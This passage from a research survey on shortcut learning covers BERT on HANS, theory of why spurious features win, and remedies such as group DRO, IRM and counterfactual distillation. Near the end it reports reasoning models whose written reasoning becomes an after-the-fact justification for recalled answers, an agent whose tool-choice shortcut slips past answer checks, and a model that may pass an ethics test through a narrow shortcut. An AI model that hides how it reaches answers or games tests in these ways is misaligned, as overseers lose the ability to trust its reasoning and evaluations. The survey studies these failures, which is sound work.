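They used the same design to study a shortcut based on gender. They fine-tuned 100 BERT models to rate how similar two sentences are, and the models' ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. For a range of occupations, they then compared how similar each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". The difference between the two ratings correlated with the actual share of women in each occupation at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model. Some models relied on gender much more than others, although their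 test scores differed little.

In image recognition, 50 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different random seeds averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the models averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

### Why the easier rule tends to win

All four of the sources of inductive bias that Geirhos and colleagues list play a part here.

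The architecture limits which rules a model can represent. The Decomposable Attention model cannot distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor", so no training data could teach it to handle sentences that swap subject and object. ESIM can represent word order but apparently did not use it on HANS.

The training data affect how quickly a model learns each feature, as well as which rules fit. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyze this in linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. They split the network's output into components, and the error in each component shrinks in proportion to *e*^(−*ηλt*), where *t* is training time, *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is the component's eigenvalue. When the examples form clusters, components that point towards larger clusters tend to have larger eigenvalues,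 so the network learns them sooner. If most examples share a shortcut feature, those examples form the large clusters.

The larger clusters also have more influence after training. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the size of the weight on a cluster's direction is

*w* = *πm* / (*v* + *πm*²),

where *π* is the cluster's share of the examples, *m* is the distance of its centre from the origin, and *v* is the average variance within clusters. If *m* is 1 and *v* is 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.82, and one with 5% gets 0.33. If the clusters had no internal variance, both would get a weight of 1. The formula assumes a linear network and squared error, but Lim and colleagues found similar patterns in experiments with ResNet-18.

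The loss function matters because training usually minimizes the average loss, and 261 pairs out of 392,702 contribute little to that average. Some researchers also blame shortcuts on the tendency of common losses to favour the boundary with the widest margin between classes. Lim and colleagues show that a shortcut can still dominate when a penalty limits the margin, so this tendency cannot be the only cause.

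*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves, in a simple case, that the optimisation method SGD prioritises a shortcut. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as XOR. The third number, which is the shortcut, equals the label except in a share *p* of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. XOR therefore fits every example, while copying the third number fails on that share, which models rare counterexamples. XOR is harder to learn because neither of the first two numbers predicts the label by itself.

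The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each batch of new examples. Both features grow at first, but the spurious feature grows much faster because the third number predicts the label by itself. The network soon predicts the labels of examples that fit the shortcut with high confidence, so these examples barely change its weights and the XOR feature almost stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network still relies on the shortcut after as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature. As *d* grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the counterexamples.

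The proof requires an extremely strong correlation, with *p* shrinking towards zero faster than 1/log *d* as *d* grows. It also assumes a wide enough network, small starting weights and large batches, and it covers only a limited period of training. The paper's simulations suggest that when *p* is constant and large enough, the network can eventually learn XOR, although it also keeps the spurious feature.

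They also analyze a simplified model with a single unit and constant *p*. Once the spurious feature has levelled off, the XOR feature initially grows at the rate

2*p*(1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

This is about 0.40 if 10% of the examples are counterexamples, 0.09 if 1% are, and 0.014 if 0.1% are. If training stops too soon, a learner can therefore end up with a shortcut that the data count against.

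### Blaming the data or the learner

In the HANS paper, McCoy and colleagues attribute the models' failures mostly to their training set, MNLI. Earlier work had found that BERT does well on tasks that require telling subjects from objects, yet their BERT model scored 0% on subject-object swaps. They conclude that BERT probably had the grammatical information, but that MNLI did not make clear how to use it for inference. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set also greatly improved most of the models.

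This shows that better data can fix the problem, but not that both rules fit MNLI equally well. SPINN did better than ESIM and Decomposable Attention on cases where the subsequence and constituent heuristics give the wrong answer, and McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that MNLI contains some usable evidence against the heuristics. This support is weak, because SPINN also received parse trees as input and its best score was only 11%. The 100 BERT runs are stronger evidence against blaming the data alone, since one run scored 0% on swaps and another scored 66% after training on the same examples.

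Different learners also pick up different shortcuts from MNLI. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model suggest superficial patterns that might predict the labels. They edited sentence pairs to remove each pattern without changing the correct label, and checked whether a classifier became less confident in the label associated with that pattern. Nine of the ten patterns they tested affected BERT, but only six affected RoBERTa, a closely related model. RoBERTa was unaffected by patterns associated with "contradiction" that influenced BERT.

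The best explanation for the HANS failures is therefore that MNLI favours the intended rule so slightly that a modest bias towards word overlap can outweigh the evidence. Some structural conflict may also contribute. Models can beat chance on such datasets by reading only the hypothesis, because crowd workers' hypotheses contain patterns that help predict the label. When the meaning of a pair leaves the label unclear, using these patterns could improve a model's score where better understanding would not.

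### Shortcuts in newer language models

Models trained on MNLI still tend to do badly on HANS. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that its baseline models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, though this is correct for only half. When the researchers added graphs of each sentence's meaning to the text, the models answered "non-entailment" for about 87% of the pairs, also far from half. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen, two families of large language models, on a small part of MNLI. The models scored 39.2% and 45.1% on the non-entailment pairs, well above the original BERT but still below chance.

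HANS tests for heuristics that training on MNLI encourages, so models that answer from a prompt without that training need other tests. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models usually did better on inference pairs involving metaphors when the two sentences shared more words. This is only a correlation, and sentence length may explain part of it.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with nested clauses. Some sentences described plausible events, so a model might guess who did what without following the grammar. On hard questions about plausible sentences at the sixth level of complexity, a Claude model scored 18.0% without extended reasoning and 58.8% with it. On easy questions at that level, reasoning raised its accuracy by 48.9 points for implausible sentences but only 13.7 for plausible ones. This suggests that without reasoning,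 the Claude model relied partly on plausibility. But Gemini and DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern, gaining more on plausible sentences.

A model's written reasoning can hide a shortcut. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. If a model has already seen a problem, it may be able to recall the answer, and a reward based only on the answer is the same whether the model recalled it or reasoned its way to it. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) examined models whose reinforcement learning problems overlapped with their earlier training data. The answer was detectable in the models' internal activity before they had done much reasoning. The researchers conclude that the written reasoning had become a justification after the fact.

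The reward signal may contain spurious correlations too. Ravuru and Srivastava found superficial patterns that predict the preferred answers in RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score answers during training. They did not test whether any reward model uses these patterns.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Spurious Tool Use* that an agent can also learn a shortcut for choosing its tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 maths problems, where a Python interpreter is useful. They added an irrelevant marker, such as "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]", to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. The marker and the question type were therefore completely confounded, and the rules "search when the question is factual" and "search when the marker is present" lead to the same choices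 throughout training.

They then added the marker to maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 84.4% to 83.0%, so checking only the answers would have missed the shortcut. With a different cue, an instruction to put the answer in special tags, the search rate on GSM8K rose by 9.5 percentage points and accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%.

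Complete confounding did not always produce a shortcut. When Yang and colleagues marked the factual questions with cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, the cues raised searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. The correlation in training was just as perfect, so the difference probably comes from what the model already associated with each cue. Programming cues on the maths problems also did not make the agent use Python much more on factual questions. Accuracy rose during training on the factual questions but not on the maths, so Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent must learn to use a tool well before it can learn a shortcut to it. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two tasks.

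They also weakened the correlation for the answer-tag cue. The cue raised searches on DeepMath, a harder set of maths problems, by 21.7 points when all the training examples with the cue were factual questions, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were. Each condition had only one training run, so the apparent threshold may not be real. The 100 BERT models show how misleading a single run can be.

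## Proposed fixes and what each adds to the data

When a marker accompanies every factual question, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, a training method that treats the marker and the question alike has no basis for making the agent respond to one rather than the other. Photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand illustrate why.

1. Record each photograph as an animal, a background and a label. In every record, both features match the label.
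2. Now exchange the two features, so that the animal column becomes the background column and vice versa. Because the columns always agree, the records stay exactly the same.
3. Suppose a training method treats the two features alike. Then exchanging them in the data must exchange them in the learned rule, turning an animal rule into a background rule.
4. But the data did not change, so the learned rule cannot change either. The method therefore cannot favour the animal. It can only use both features equally or pick one at random.

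A method that treats the features differently has a related problem. In the example from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, one team might want to classify each bird by its own features and another by its habitat. If every photographed waterbird is over water, the teams have the same photographs and labels, so any method gives them both the same rule. When bird and background don't match, that rule must be wrong for at least one team.

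The argument covers only complete confounding. If some camels stand on grass, exchanging the features changes the records.

Real learners do not treat features alike. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well during training, so the preference for colour came from the learner. Pretrained models also have preferences they acquired from their earlier data.

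Such a preference breaks the tie, but it is an added assumption, and the confounded data cannot show whether it suits the task. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, note that a model should usually rely on an object's shape, but that colour or texture may be the better choice for traffic signs or medical images. Pretraining probably helped keep programming cues from misleading Yang and colleagues' agent, but it hurt when PubMedCLIP grouped X-rays by their printed text.

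Teney and colleagues also argue that scaling up data and architectures alone cannot produce task-specific knowledge. That is true if the new data contain the same spurious correlation, but a much larger dataset may well include exceptions such as cows on beaches.

### Adding counterexamples

The most direct fix is to add examples that contradict the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%. The added pairs had the same thirty structures as HANS, but none of the pairs appeared in HANS. The retrained models generally did very well on HANS. The exception was Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order and still failed on pairs where the answer depends on it. Its MNLI accuracy also fell from 72.4% to 66.0%, while BERT's rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

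For the original models, HANS was an out-of-distribution test, which can detect a shortcut but not remove it. Once similar examples are in the training set, HANS becomes in-distribution, and a high score no longer shows that the model has learned the intended rule. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with some structures withheld from training.

BERT did well on withheld sentences that begin with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably", but it scored 0% on withheld passives whose correct label was "entailment". Its training set still included many passives labeled "non-entailment" as counterexamples to one shortcut, so it had probably learned a new shortcut of answering "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive.

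Geirhos and colleagues used a similar approach to reduce ResNet-50's reliance on texture. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. This training raised the network's share of shape choices from 22% to 81%. They used different style-transfer methods for the training and test pictures, so the network had not just adapted to one method's quirks. The disputes over what the conflicting images measure still apply.

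The repainting added the designers' judgement that a picture's label should stay the same when its texture changes, and it required no new photographs. But it made the retrained network less accurate on ordinary photographs, where texture is useful. The retrained network's first guess was right for 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones brought this back to 76.7%.

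### How many counterexamples are enough

Langosco and colleagues studied this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so getting the coin and going to the end always coincided. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

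An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the raw score is misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But 2% is not a general threshold. Counterexamples make up 11% of the MNLI pairs to which the lexical overlap heuristic applies, and BERT still adopted the heuristic. A coin is presumably much easier to learn to recognise than the grammar of a passive sentence.

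The kind of counterexample matters too. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to scatter the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped using location. This may be because going to the corner still brings an agent close to cheese that is only slightly displaced.

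### Giving more weight to the counterexamples already there

When a dataset already contains rare counterexamples, designers can give them more weight in training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) do this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

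The designers first sort the training images into groups by label and background, which here gives four groups. Instead of averaging the loss over all the images, group DRO computes the average loss *L*(*θ*, *g*) of a model with weights *θ* on each group *g*, and looks for the weights that achieve

min over *θ* of [max over *g* of *L*(*θ*, *g*)].

The method minimizes the worst group's loss. Its algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the model to reduce the weighted total loss.

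This works poorly if the network can memorise its training set. The loss on the 56 images then falls to nearly zero, as it does on the other images, so group DRO has nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited memorisation, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. The table shows test accuracy in the worst group for Waterbirds and for a hair-colour task on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare.

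| Dataset and training settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Under ordinary training, limiting memorisation worsened performance on the rare group, because a network that cannot fit every image fails to fit the rare ones first.

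Group DRO can also help under structural conflict, because it scores a model by its error rate on its worst group instead of its overall error rate. In the earlier example with hazy photographs, using the background as a fallback gave a lower overall error rate than the animal rule. But about one in 20 photographs with a mismatched background is hazy, so the fallback gets about 5% of that group wrong, while the animal rule's error rate is still 2.5%. The animal rule therefore scores better under group DRO.

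Under complete confounding, however, the mismatched groups are empty, and no weighting of the other groups can separate the two rules.

Group DRO also requires somebody to know the spurious feature and label it in every training image. *Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids most of this labelling. It trains an ordinary model, finds the training examples that the model gets wrong, and gives those examples more weight when training a second model. Designers need group labels only for a smaller validation set, which they use to choose settings. The method relies on the first model learning the shortcut before the intended rule, so that its mistakes are mostly counterexamples. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that if the first model memorises the training set, it makes no mistakes. If the training set contains no counterexamples, any mistakes the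 first model makes give no information about the shortcut.

A less demanding option, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrains only the last layer of a trained network on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. This assumes that the network has learned the intended feature but gives it too little weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that the assumptions behind both this method and Just Train Twice still lack a theoretical justification.

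The retraining examples should also be ones the network was not trained on, since it may have memorised those. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) therefore trains the feature extractor and the final classifier on separate parts of the data, and reports that this consistently compares well with group DRO and Just Train Twice.

### Comparing training environments

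Designers can record which environment each example came from instead of labelling the spurious feature. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed using this information to look for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. The practical version adds a penalty whenever adjusting the classifier for a single environment would reduce the loss there.

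"Invariant Risk Minimization" uses coloured images of handwritten digits in two environments as its main example. The digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour predicts it 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Colour is the better predictor in the pooled data. Designers can see that its relationship with the label is unstable only if they compare the environments.

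The method adds data, but it also assumes that the intended relationship stays the same in every environment while the spurious one varies. The assumption fails if grass accompanies every cow in every environment, because the grass rule is then as stable as the animal rule. It can also fail because the intended relationship varies, as in Zech and colleagues' X-rays, where the labelling standard differed between sources.

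Even when the assumption holds, there may be too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that in a linear model the method can fail unless there are more environments than spurious features. In nonlinear models, it can fail badly on test data that differ too much from the training data.

### Training rival models and choosing between them

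Teney and colleagues accept that several rules fit the data and try to learn them all. They tested this on collages of four small pictures, such as a handwritten digit and a vehicle, each of which predicts the label perfectly in training. In each of four test sets, a different picture still predicts the label and the other three are random. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 99.8% on the test set where the digit predicted the label and about 50%, or chance, on the other three.

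The method trains several networks at once with two extra penalties. The first discourages any two networks from being sensitive to the same small changes in an image. Alone, it tends to make each network depend on a few isolated pixels, so the second encourages sensitivity to changes that occur in natural images. With eight networks and some fine-tuning, the best network for each of the four test sets averaged 84.8%, close to the 85.5% reached by networks trained directly on data like the test sets.

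These figures assume that somebody picks the right network each time, which is impossible using only the original data. The method also used unlabeled images from the test sets, in which the four pictures appear in new combinations.

On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images to be classified as tumour or normal, the same approach raised accuracy at unfamiliar hospitals from 68.4% to 82.5%, again assuming perfect selection. The network that did best at one set of unfamiliar hospitals was typically not the best at another. But this underdetermination was transient, since fewer than 1,000 labeled images from the target hospitals would have been enough to choose well. Accuracy on those images correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on the rest.

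Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) take a similar approach in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They train classifiers that agree on the labeled data but disagree on unlabeled data from the new setting, then use a few new labels to choose between them. The disagreements show which examples are worth labeling. Teney and colleagues object that methods of this kind learn only two models, too few for a dataset with four cues.

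### Letting a person correct the model

People can also correct a model after looking at how it makes decisions. One way is Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) develop further in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. An image generator makes small changes to a picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then decides whether the answer should have changed. For example, the generator might turn a blond woman into a blond man, and the classifier might change its answer to "not blond". The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so the edited picture goes into the training set with its original label, "blond".

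CFKD can therefore work even under complete confounding, because the generator supplies the missing pictures and the teacher supplies the missing judgement.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compared CFKD with group DRO, last-layer retraining, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. The last two find a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to it.

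Most of the datasets had 800 training images, with eight in each rare group. The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups, with correct group labels given to the methods that need them. In the second Camelyon17 row, one of the four groups was rare instead of two.

| Task (shortcut) | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
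| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17, two rare groups (hospital colouring) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Camelyon17, one rare group (hospital colouring) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

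CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine comparisons, but the comparisons were not entirely fair. Bender helped develop CFKD, and its teacher in these experiments was a model trained on data without the spurious correlation, rather than a person. The other methods had no such teacher. Last-layer retraining also had to reuse images from the original training set, most of which the network already classified perfectly, so it had little error left to learn from.

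On the second version of Camelyon17, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge the generated tissue images.

The other methods depend on group labels, which are hard to get. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them by sorting heatmaps into clusters, the technique that had exposed the aeroplane shortcut. This worked well for background brightness but failed completely for gender. In one dataset, only 20% of the 30 images it put into a rare group belonged there.

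Choosing settings was also unreliable, because the validation sets contained only two images from each rare group. A network could get both right by luck, which was especially a problem for RR-ClArC because it has many settings to tune. Delzer and Bender also cite earlier benchmarks in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat specialised methods.

### Training on reasons as well as cases

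A label gives the right answer without the reason for it, and designers can try to supply the reason too. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the training situations were very different from the test. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

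Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The model may have learned a shortcut, a rule that fits only that narrow kind of dilemma but is enough to pass the test. Another possible explanation is that the audits covered behaviour that the training cases gave the model no chance to learn.
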